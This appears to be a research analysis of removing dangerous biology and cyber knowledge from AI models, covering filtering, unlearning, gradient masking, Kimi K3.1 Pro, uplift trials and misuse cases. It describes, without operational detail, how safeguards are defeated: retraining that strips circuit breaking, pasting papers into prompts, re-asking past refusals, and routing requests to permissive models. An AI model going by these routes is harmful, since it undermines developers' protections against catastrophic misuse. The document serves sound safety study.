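- Maiwald and colleagues retrained their models on the same task they tested, with proteins from the same families. O'Brien and colleagues trained on papers and then set an exam, so their models had to pick up facts from one kind of text and use them in another.

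The choice of measure may matter most. Glarou and Jaggi's medical models needed as few as 100,000 tokens to catch up when judged by how well they predicted medical papers. The figures in these studies therefore differ by a factor of about 10,000, so none of them can be taken as the amount of retraining that filtering can withstand.

### OpenAI's worst case

These studies compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how dangerous it could become. OpenAI studied this in 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues made gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. For biology, they trained it by rewarding good performance on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the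 web, so the attack combined retraining with in-context supply.

The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High danger level in both subjects. It was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. OpenAI took this as a reason to go ahead with the release.

This approach measures absolute ability, which matters more for misuse than the gap between two models. But the reassuring result may be due more to the model's limits than to any safeguard, so a stronger model with the same safeguards could fail. OpenAI had reported filtering the training data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that no company reporting such filtering had explained how much data it removed or what effect this had. They also note that OpenAI gave no figures for the amount of retraining, so outsiders can't tell how hard its attackers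 tried.

### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

Retraining a model takes some skill, but almost anyone can paste a document into its prompt. In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argue that this is a problem even for perfect removal, because removal only controls what a model learns in training. If the model can also learn from its prompt, it will behave as though it knew whatever someone puts there. They conclude that developers would still have to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

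O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removed knowledge can be put back through the prompt, using 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped a lot. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's handling of dangerous text wherever the text comes from, so the model often failed even when the answer was in its prompt. But retraining removes circuit breaking, and the model can then use the abstract. None of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplying the information in the prompt.

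This was an easy test for the attacker. Each abstract contained the answer, and O'Brien and colleagues had asked for questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial. So a person who had the right abstract would hardly have needed the model. The result shows that a filtered model can find answers in a text about the forbidden subject, but not that it could combine 50 papers into a workable plan or identify one that was wrong.

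The filtered models still performed slightly worse than the unfiltered one, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model does best when it can combine what it knows with what it reads. If so, filtering might give more protection on harder tasks, where documents leave out what their writers expect a specialist to know. This is worth testing on a stronger model.

How much someone has to put in the prompt depends on what the model is missing. O'Brien and colleagues also tested small models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. With a few examples in the prompt, these models complied with harmful requests more easily than unfiltered models did. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. This makes sense, because a few examples can convey a tone but not a branch of virology.

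### What changes as models improve

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on passages of 2,048 tokens. The papers in their retraining set averaged about 6,000 tokens, so a typical one was too long to fit in a single passage. A million-token prompt can hold about 160 of these papers, a fair-sized reading list on a narrow subject.

With a search tool, the attacker doesn't need to know which papers matter. A capable agent can follow references, compare sources and go back for whatever is missing, though it can't find information that nobody has published. O'Brien now gives this kind of search much more weight than the 2025 paper did, because agents also do the work that follows.

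Better models may also need less data to relearn a subject. Maiwald and colleagues had expected this of their larger models, which did learn faster from each step of retraining. But those models also had more to recover, and this outweighed the faster learning. In more capable models, the faster learning could matter more. For example, a model that had twice as much to recover but learned three times as fast would need a third less data. Marosi and Antal found that general progress made a withheld skill easier to regain, which suggests that such a shift is possible. Scarce data, which is O'Brien and colleagues' main hope, would then offer less protection.

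Continual learning could bring the knowledge back without any attack. If a provider updates one shared model on all its customers' work, a vaccine laboratory's ordinary use could gradually teach the model what the developer had filtered out. Every other customer would then have access to that knowledge.

The evidence on this is only indirect. Retraining on Wikipedia didn't restore any of the missing biology, which suggests that most everyday work wouldn't either. But training on non-viral proteins restored some of the missing ability with viral ones, and a laboratory's work is much more like the protein training.

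After release, a developer could filter the data the model learns from, as it filtered the original training data, but this would make the model worse at legitimate biology. Keeping each customer's updates separate would stop knowledge from spreading between customers, but a malicious customer could still teach their own copy. If the model stores what it learns as written notes, the provider can read and delete them, but changes to the weights are as hard to inspect as the rest of the network.

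### Whether a provider can block the supply

Every prompt, search result and training file given to a closed model has to pass through the provider's servers, so the provider can see the material until someone steals the weights. Blocking dangerous material is harder, because the provider has to recognise it without also shutting out legitimate users.

O'Brien and colleagues' word list gives a crude idea of how hard it would be for a provider to screen documents. Suppose one document in 10,000 was dangerous and the list caught 98% of those. If it flagged 8.4% of all documents, as it did with web text, the provider would have about 860 flagged documents for every dangerous one caught. Modern classifiers should do far better than a word list, but even a perfect one couldn't tell a user's purpose from the documents alone.

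Removal helps the provider detect misuse, because an attacker then has to supply whole papers, which are easier to recognise than a disguised question. The provider can also leave some sources out of its own search tool.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could itself supply dual-use material in context, from a database that the model can reach only when it is working for a trusted user. This would avoid the cost of training a second model for virologists. It would work best if filtered models used documents as well as unfiltered ones do, but that ability also makes them vulnerable to an attacker who supplies documents of their own.

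Filtering has another advantage for providers that let customers fine-tune their models. A provider can reject training files that contain dangerous material, but circuit breaking failed even when the file was harmless. Filtering survived the same training, so a provider wouldn't have to restore the protection after each customer's changes.

Against a determined attacker, the protection still depends on the provider's classifiers, and AISI's experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. An attacker who has to supply the knowledge must get a whole set of documents past the classifiers as well as the request, possibly many times. That should be harder than getting only the request past them, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't test their filtered models behind classifiers, so their results don't measure how much harder.

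## Whether dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can also damage useful knowledge, or leave some of the dangerous knowledge behind. Sometimes the same skill has both harmful and useful applications. A person who can find the bug that crashes a program can often find the bug that lets an intruder in. In other cases the two kinds of knowledge are distinct, but whoever labels the training data misses some of the dangerous kind, such as a paragraph on growing a pathogen in the middle of an article about farming. Better labelling would help only in these cases, because it can't separate the harmful and useful applications of a single skill.

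### Facts and skills

Barez and colleagues think unlearning is best suited to protecting privacy, because a person's address appears in particular documents that a developer can identify. A dangerous capability, however, may not appear in any document. Unlearning is meant to make the model forget a chosen set of examples and to leave everything unrelated unchanged. It can do both perfectly without removing a capability that comes from combining several harmless things that weren't among the examples.

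They see the same difficulty with jailbreaks. A developer can remove the effects of corrupted training data, but some ways around a model's safeguards rely on abilities the model needs. For example, a model that can follow instructions and play a role can also follow an instruction to play a villain.

Barez and colleagues argue from examples and other people's experiments, so they can't say how often harmless pieces combine into something dangerous. That probably depends on whether the developer wants to remove a fact or a skill. Few documents mention a narrow fact such as the effect of one mutation on one virus, and few people need it, so a developer could remove it without making the model much less useful.

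Finding software flaws is a much broader skill. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but never checks the name's length, so a longer name overwrites whatever is stored next to it. A programmer fixing this flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to notice the missing check, work out which input causes trouble and confirm it by running the program. Their work differs only afterwards, when the programmer adds the check and the attacker looks for a way to use the overwritten memory to run their own code.

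A developer might therefore keep the model's ability to find flaws and try to remove only this last step, called exploitation. Texts about exploitation are more specialised and easier to recognise. But exploitation also draws on knowledge of memory and processors and persistence through many failed attempts, both of which ordinary programming teaches.

### The Kimi K3.1 Pro experiment

Moonshot, the Chinese developer mentioned in the replies to O'Brien's post, tried something like this in October 2026. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, hundreds of times more than any model in the filtering experiments. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training in hundreds of subjects after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

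As Moonshot scaled up this later training, the model steadily became better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general text for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and the final training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

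It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model got the program, its source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the original K3 had scored only 33%.

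The drop of 9.5 points may amount to very few tasks. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, which reprints Moonshot's benchmark results, gives scores of 85.7% for a DeepSeek model and 57.1% for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, on the same test. All five scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21:

| Model | Score | Tasks, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 7 |
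| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The test could also have 42 tasks, or another multiple of 21. But if it has 21, the model gained 12 tasks from the later training without the removal and 10 with it, so the measured effect of the removal is two tasks, which could easily be luck. If the removal did nothing and the two versions differed on exactly two tasks, both differences would favour the version without the removal a quarter of the time.

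The effect could also be larger than it looks. The unfiltered version solved nearly everything, so a harder test might have shown a wider gap between the two versions.

Nobody outside Moonshot has confirmed the comparison. When Moonshot announced the model, the Indian Express noted that its results were unverified. Moonshot published the weights on 5 November, so outsiders can now test the released version. To measure what the removal did, they would also need the unfiltered version.

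The independent evidence so far concerns the model's absolute ability, and it isn't reassuring. Colville reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that K3.1 Pro scored highest among open-weight models on the company's own cybersecurity tests. It also found that the model never refused a question on safety grounds. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored only three percentage points higher than K3.1 Pro on one important cybersecurity benchmark.

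Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A model can meet this standard and still be very good at hacking, and Moonshot didn't claim to have made the model harmless.

### Why the skill survived

Moonshot concluded that better general coding data had also made the model better at cybersecurity. Colville takes this as a sign that filtering slows a capability's growth but doesn't stop it if general coding ability keeps improving. This fits the earlier experiments, in which filtered models still improved as they got larger. Software flaws are also probably among the easiest things for a model to work out without being taught.

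But there are two other explanations, and Moonshot's figures can't rule them out.

K3.1 Pro may have used security knowledge it already had from K3, its starting point, because the reported removal covered only later training. Rathi and Radford's medical filtering was also far less effective when it started partway through training. The reinforcement learning may then have taught K3.1 Pro to use its existing security knowledge more persistently and over longer tasks.

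The filter may also have missed a lot. Ordinary code repositories contain bug reports, security patches and discussions of crashes, and a developer who keeps general coding data will keep many of them. Maier points out that Moonshot released no information about its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of this material remained.

If the skill came from general coding ability, Moonshot would have had to make the model a worse programmer to remove it. If the knowledge came from K3, starting the filtering earlier would help, and if the filter missed it, better labels would help. A developer could test these explanations by training two smaller models from scratch on the same ordinary code, adding all recognisable security material to only one of them, and comparing how well they exploit vulnerabilities as their general coding improves.

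K3 provides some evidence that a model can be good at coding without being equally good at exploiting software flaws. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July 2026 for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 averaged 32.2%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models took full control in 20 of the 41 cases and K3 in none, although K3 was close to them on general benchmarks.

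The Decoder suggests an explanation for the gap. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with hacking, so those answers would have included a lot of good programming but very little exploitation. If this is right, K3 was an accidental experiment in data filtering, and the filtering worked for a time. But the accusation is unproven, and K3 may have been weak at exploitation for some other reason.

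The gap had narrowed considerably by October. Moonshot reports an ExploitBench score of 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, more than double K3's. The company ran this test itself, possibly under different conditions, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But Moonshot's internal test shows a similar increase, and both increases came after the company had removed security material from the later training.

Some separation remains. The table compares K3.1 Pro with two closed models, using the results that ITHome reprints.

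| Test | Subject | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | General coding | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | General coding | 75.5 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Program Bench | General coding | 31.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| ExploitBench | Exploitation | 74.7 | 100 | 91.0 |
| ExploitGym | Exploitation | 20.7 | 42.4 | 34.5 |

K3.1 Pro matches the closed models on two of the coding tests but is well behind on both exploitation tests. The removal may have contributed to the gap in exploitation, but K3 was already much weaker at exploitation than at coding, and K3.1 Pro is also well behind on Program Bench.

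Other Chinese companies have taken similar steps, partly because their government has proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. Alibaba released its latest flagship model but withheld the weights, which protects against misuse even if the dangerous skill can't be separated from the useful one. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive cyber material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but couldn't eliminate the risk.

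### When the labels are wrong

Labelling matters most in subjects where dangerous knowledge is distinct enough to remove. Checking every document in a pretraining set is expensive, so developers rely on word lists and small classifiers, which mistakenly delete some harmless text and leave some dangerous text for the model to learn from.

The number of dangerous documents that a developer can afford to miss depends on how quickly the model learns. Suppose a training set contains N dangerous documents and a model needs n of them to acquire the capability. The filter works only if the share it misses is less than

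n / N

Suppose the training data contains 100,000 dangerous documents. A filter that catches 98% of them leaves 2,000, which is safe if the model needs 5,000 to learn the dangerous capability. If its successor needs only 1,000, the filter has to catch more than 99%, and if a later model needs 100, more than 99.9%. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, and developers usually train them on more text, so the number of dangerous documents in the data may grow while the number a model needs shrinks. The last few dangerous documents are also likely to be the ones that most resemble harmless text, so catching them means discarding more useful text.

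Real learning is more gradual than this, and Marosi and Antal's rule for the odds gives a milder result. If full training gave odds of success of 9 to 1 (a 90% success rate) and no training gave odds near zero, a model that learned from 2% of the relevant examples would have odds of 0.18 to 1, or about a 15% chance of success. The delay they measured also hardly changed with model size, although it should have shrunk if larger models had made much better use of the remaining examples.

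A 15% success rate could still be dangerous if an attacker could try repeatedly and tell when an attempt had worked. Attackers can often do this in cybersecurity, but it is much harder in biology.

### Selective gradient masking

Researchers designed a form of gradient routing for exactly this problem. Selective gradient masking, which dates from December 2025, sets aside some of the network's weights for the subject that the developer wants to remove. Training normally adjusts every weight using the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the effect of each weight on the model's error. When the model reads a document labelled as dangerous, the method instead updates the weights by

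θ ← θ − η · m · ∇L

where θ is the list of weights, ∇L is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. The mask m is 1 for the dedicated weights and 0 for all the others, so only the dedicated weights change. After training, the developer deletes them. GRAM is less strict, because it lets the general weights learn from some of the labelled text.

As with GRAM, the advantage over filtering comes from unlabelled documents. The dedicated weights may already handle the subject well, which would leave less for the general weights to learn from those documents.

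The training objective roughly explains why the general weights learn less from a token that the dedicated weights already help predict. Training pushes up the probability of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the general weights alone would give the token a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9. If the dedicated weights raise that probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so the general weights learn about a ninth as much from that token. This assumes that the dedicated weights are switched on when the model reads unlabelled text, and that labelled examples have already taught them something useful about that text.

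The researchers tested selective gradient masking in two ways. They trained a model on artificial text in two languages and removed one language, and they trained another on English Wikipedia and removed biology. In both tests, they compared how much of the unwanted subject each method removed with how much it damaged everything else. When some of the labels were wrong, selective gradient masking balanced the two better than data filtering or an earlier version of gradient routing.

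Restoring the removed knowledge also took seven times as many steps of further training as it did after RMU. However, RMU mostly hides knowledge, so this is a low standard, and the comparison doesn't show that masking would stop an attacker with good data.

Other methods, including GRAM and Lee and colleagues' distillation, have also worked when some labels were missing. These results make imperfect labelling look like much less of an obstacle than it did when filtering was the only option. But the subjects tested, such as a whole language or all of biology, are much easier to recognise than the details of a weapon. The dedicated weights can pick up knowledge from documents the labelling missed only if those documents are similar enough to the labelled ones from which the weights learned the subject.

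Masking also doesn't help much with a skill like exploiting software vulnerabilities if the model learns it from ordinary programming. The text it learns from is correctly labelled as harmless, so the skill is stored in the general weights. A developer could label all code as dangerous, but deleting the dedicated weights would then leave a model that couldn't program.

### The cost to legitimate work

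Filtering has lowered scores on general exams only slightly, and unlearning has usually lowered them more. O'Brien and colleagues' filters reduced the MMLU score by less than two points, while the unlearning method RMU reduced the score of Wang and colleagues' larger model by about five. The damage tends to be greatest in subjects close to the removed knowledge, and averaging those subjects with history and law in a general exam can hide it.

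Barez and colleagues warn that combining several safety measures can compound the damage. A developer who wants to remove parts of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity should therefore test the final model, because measuring three small losses separately may not show the total.

These exams also don't measure the effect on the people who lose the most. In every experiment, a lower score on dangerous biology counts as a success, but a virologist who needs the same knowledge for a vaccine can no longer get it from the model. None of the experiments measured how much slower or worse such a person's work became. The number of people affected probably ranges from a handful, if the model loses knowledge of one property of one virus, to most of the software industry, if it loses the ability to find bugs.

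The loss to defenders is clearest in Moonshot's case. The company argued that open models help people secure their own software, especially old code that rarely gets a security review. If Moonshot's figures are right, K3.1 Pro fails on 19% of the exploitation tasks, compared with 9.5% for the unfiltered version, so a security team testing its own systems with K3.1 Pro would fail twice as often, and so would an attacker.

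Ding and Anderson report that the recent Chinese models have weaker offensive abilities but better defensive ones, which is possible because a programmer can fix a missing check without exploiting it. But defenders often write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to decide which flaws to fix first. A model that couldn't write exploits would be less useful to them, even if it wrote excellent repairs.

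Moonshot's results give little evidence of how much the removal harmed general ability. K3.1 Pro did better than K3 in Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real user sessions. According to ITHome, the estimated improvement over the average model rose from 0.9% for K3 to 5.1% for K3.1 Pro. The removal evidently didn't prevent progress, but it may have slowed it. To show how much, Moonshot would have to publish the unfiltered version's scores on ordinary coding as well as on exploitation.

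A provider of closed models can spare vetted specialists this loss by giving them a version that keeps the knowledge. The developer of an open-weight model can't publish such a version, because attackers could download it too. It could keep the full version on its own servers for approved users, but a hospital or government agency that wanted an open model to keep its data on site would have to use the weaker one.

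## What removal does to the risk of catastrophic misuse

Removing knowledge from a model makes an attack less likely only if the attacker would not have gotten that knowledge elsewhere. Someone who intends to cause a catastrophe also needs materials, the practical skill to use them, and a way to avoid detection until it is too late to be stopped. Removal affects these requirements to different degrees.

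| Requirement | Effect of removal on a biological attack | Effect of removal on a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | None | None |
| Knowledge | Direct, if the attacker has no other source | Direct, but the model may re-derive it |
| Materials | None | None, and the attacker needs little beyond a computer |
| Practical skill | Partial, because the model coaches but a person does the work | Large, because the model can do the work itself |
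| Avoiding detection | Slight | Some, if the removal covers how intruders hide |

Removal could therefore do more to prevent a cyberattack than a biological attack. But hacking skill is much harder to remove than facts about pathogens, as Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests.

For someone who already intends an attack, the chance of success is roughly

P = k · m · s · d

where k is the chance of getting the knowledge, m of getting the materials, s of doing the practical work properly and d of escaping detection, each assuming that the earlier steps went well. Halving k halves P, however small the other numbers are. But removal can't push k below what the attacker could manage with books, the internet and other people. If k is 50% with an unprotected model and 40% without one, perfect removal cuts P by a fifth. If k is 50% with the model and only 5% without it, perfect removal cuts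 P by nine tenths. The benefit of removal therefore depends on the model's uplift, and very few studies have measured uplift in a real laboratory.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such study, a randomised trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants had no instructions and had to work out which methods and materials to use.

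Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, this difference could easily be chance. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

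Written knowledge doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't. The models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a novice may not notice these errors. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If a filtered model would have been no better than the internet, perfect removal would have cut the success rate by 30% at the estimate of 1.42 (1 − 1/1.42) and by 62% at the top of the interval. At the bottom of the interval, the models made success less likely, so removal would have raised the success rate.

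The trial is weak evidence that models are safe. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It also left out two of the hardest parts of a real project, getting a laboratory and getting the materials, because the researchers supplied both. The models tested, which included Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

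Models have improved a lot since then, at least on tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, finds that the leading models have passed its human-expert baselines, and AISI had already reported in 2025 that models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. But Hong and colleagues' participants also had models that did well on such tests, and the models didn't help them much. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, still describes physical laboratory work as a significant constraint on what AI can do in biology.

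Specialists, whom the trial didn't include, may gain the most from AI models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents let an expert test far more designs, and that automated laboratories may eventually let models run the experiments. Experts mostly gain labour from models, as O'Brien did from his coding agents. They already have much of the knowledge that a developer would remove, so removal does less to hold them back.

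### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. CB-1 no longer applies only to the company's largest models. In June, Anthropic had called the uplift from its mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 limited, though uncertain. When it released Sonnet 5.5, it treated that model as CB-1 too and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

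No Claude model has officially crossed CB-2, the higher of Anthropic's two CB thresholds, but it has become harder to judge whether one has. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had crossed only the lower threshold, but it thought the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and it added protections aimed at both thresholds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that this is a reason to define warning levels between the two in advance, so that a company can't decide what counts after seeing the results.

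The definition of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to cover models that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model now has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but under the new wording a model could apparently help a moderately resourced, expert-backed team a great deal without crossing the threshold.

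The verdict rests partly on expert opinion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, concludes that the verdict is based mostly on exercises in which people tried to use the model for this purpose and found its strategic judgement and original ideas inadequate. Such exercises are probably more realistic than multiple-choice questions, but they are slow and hard for others to repeat.

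Removal should reduce the risk from known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) more than the risk from new ones (CB-2). A developer can find and filter out the literature on known weapons, but there is no literature on a weapon that doesn't exist yet. To stop a model from helping to invent one, a developer would have to weaken its ability to do original research in neighbouring subjects, and medical customers pay for that ability. A superhuman system could presumably do that research well, unless a lack of laboratory data held it back.

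### Scientists with their own laboratories

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the five suspicious biological cases that the company disclosed in September. The users were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, rather than novices asking for a recipe. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application looked civilian, but a military institute was going to do the work. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used two of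 Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on stronger ones would have blocked this work. Anthropic judged that the two models provided mostly clerical help.

The other three cases got past the classifiers, largely because the classifiers weren't designed to stop them. One user had Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how a family of viruses disables the immune system. The other two users worked on toxins that could become either painkillers or poisons.

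Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, was more alarmed by it than Anthropic was. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models. The published evidence doesn't settle who is right. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

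Removing knowledge of how to enhance viruses might have made a strong model as little use to the bird flu researcher as the weak ones were, without depending on a classifier. But to affect the last three cases, Anthropic would have had to remove much of the model's knowledge of immunology and toxin research, including work that leads to medicines. These users also had laboratories and trained staff, so they already met the requirements that stopped most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' study.

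### The least protected model

Anthropic banned the accounts behind the covert platform, but the operator returned within days, then changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Before each release, a test checked that questions Claude would refuse did not reach it.

An attacker can do the same with a filtered model. If c₁, c₂ and so on measure how much help each available model gives with a dangerous task, the attacker gets

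C = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Suppose the three best models score 80, 70 and 40 on a dangerous capability. If the developer of the first removes the capability entirely, the highest score available to a misuser falls only from 80 to 70. If the second developer does the same, it falls to 40. Removal by one company therefore lowers the available capability only by the gap between its model and the next best unprotected one, and that gap can change when a competitor releases a new model.

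Developers' standards vary widely. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models from 10 developers on biology questions that models should refuse, and the refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points.

Removal matters most for open-weight models, because their users can strip out the refusals. Several groups have estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones.

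| Estimate | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, based its May figure on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its three other findings cited here are from *Open-weight models*. The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the lag is almost twice what the public ones show. That would make the four-month gap nearly eight months, which is still short. None of these figures is specific to biology.

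AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests in which models carried out simulated attacks on a company's network. One open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but testers overcame the refusals by asking again. A full run cost about $85 with a closed Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3, which came out later, completed all 32 steps of one such attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards blocked nothing.

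Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them. The developer can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch, which attackers have no reason to do. AISI therefore describes the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous open model as "persistent and irreversible". Limited hardware won't stop attackers for long either, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best systems within about a year.

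The effect on overall risk is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose people make 200 serious attempts at a catastrophic attack each year, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If removal halves the chance per attempt to 0.05%, the yearly risk falls from 18% to about 9.5%. That would be a large benefit, even though any single attacker might still defeat the safeguard. But if an equally capable unfiltered model is available, all 200 attackers can use it instead, and the risk returns to 18%. If only half of them find it, the risk is about 14%.

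The example assumes that removal affects every attempt equally, which is probably wrong. If most of the danger came from a state with good laboratories, and removal mainly stopped novices, halving novices' successes would barely reduce the total danger.

### What a delay is worth

When the developer of the leading closed model removes a capability, attackers may only have to wait until an unfiltered open-weight model catches up. For attackers who would otherwise have got past the closed model's safeguards, the lag table shows roughly how long that wait is. A longer delay requires the developers of the best open-weight models to remove the capability too. People who think delay is enough expect defenders to use that time.

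Using the same invented figures, suppose the yearly risk stays at 18% for a decade, a delay postpones all of that risk by one year, and new defences would halve each attempt's chance of success.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success in ten years |
|---|---|
| No delay and no new defences | 86% |
| One-year delay, but no new defences | 83% |
| No delay, with defences ready after a year | 67% |
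| One-year delay, with defences ready by the end of it | 59% |

Without defences, the delay from removal barely reduces the risk, because nine dangerous years are nearly as bad as ten. The delay reduces the risk more than twice as much when there are defences, since it covers the year in which people would otherwise have been exposed. But the defences reduce the risk far more than the delay does, and would do so even if nobody had removed anything.

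Some defences could be ready in four to seven months. Software companies can fix known flaws, and governments can buy more of the protective equipment that factories already make. New medicines usually take much longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, even with exceptional funding and urgency. Laws are slow too. In February 2026, a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, and NTI describes its introduction as the period's most significant policy development. Even a popular bill has to pass before officials can enforce it.

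Fixing a flaw can also expose people for a while. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Anyone who can read a fix can work out what was broken, so a defender's head start depends on both how fast someone writes the fix and how fast it reaches people's computers.

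Faster progress shortens the delay from removal, and progress in cybersecurity has been speeding up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models were well ahead of both trends. If removal left a model able to complete tasks only a quarter as long, it would be two doublings behind. It would catch up in 16 months at the slower pace and in just over nine months at the faster one.

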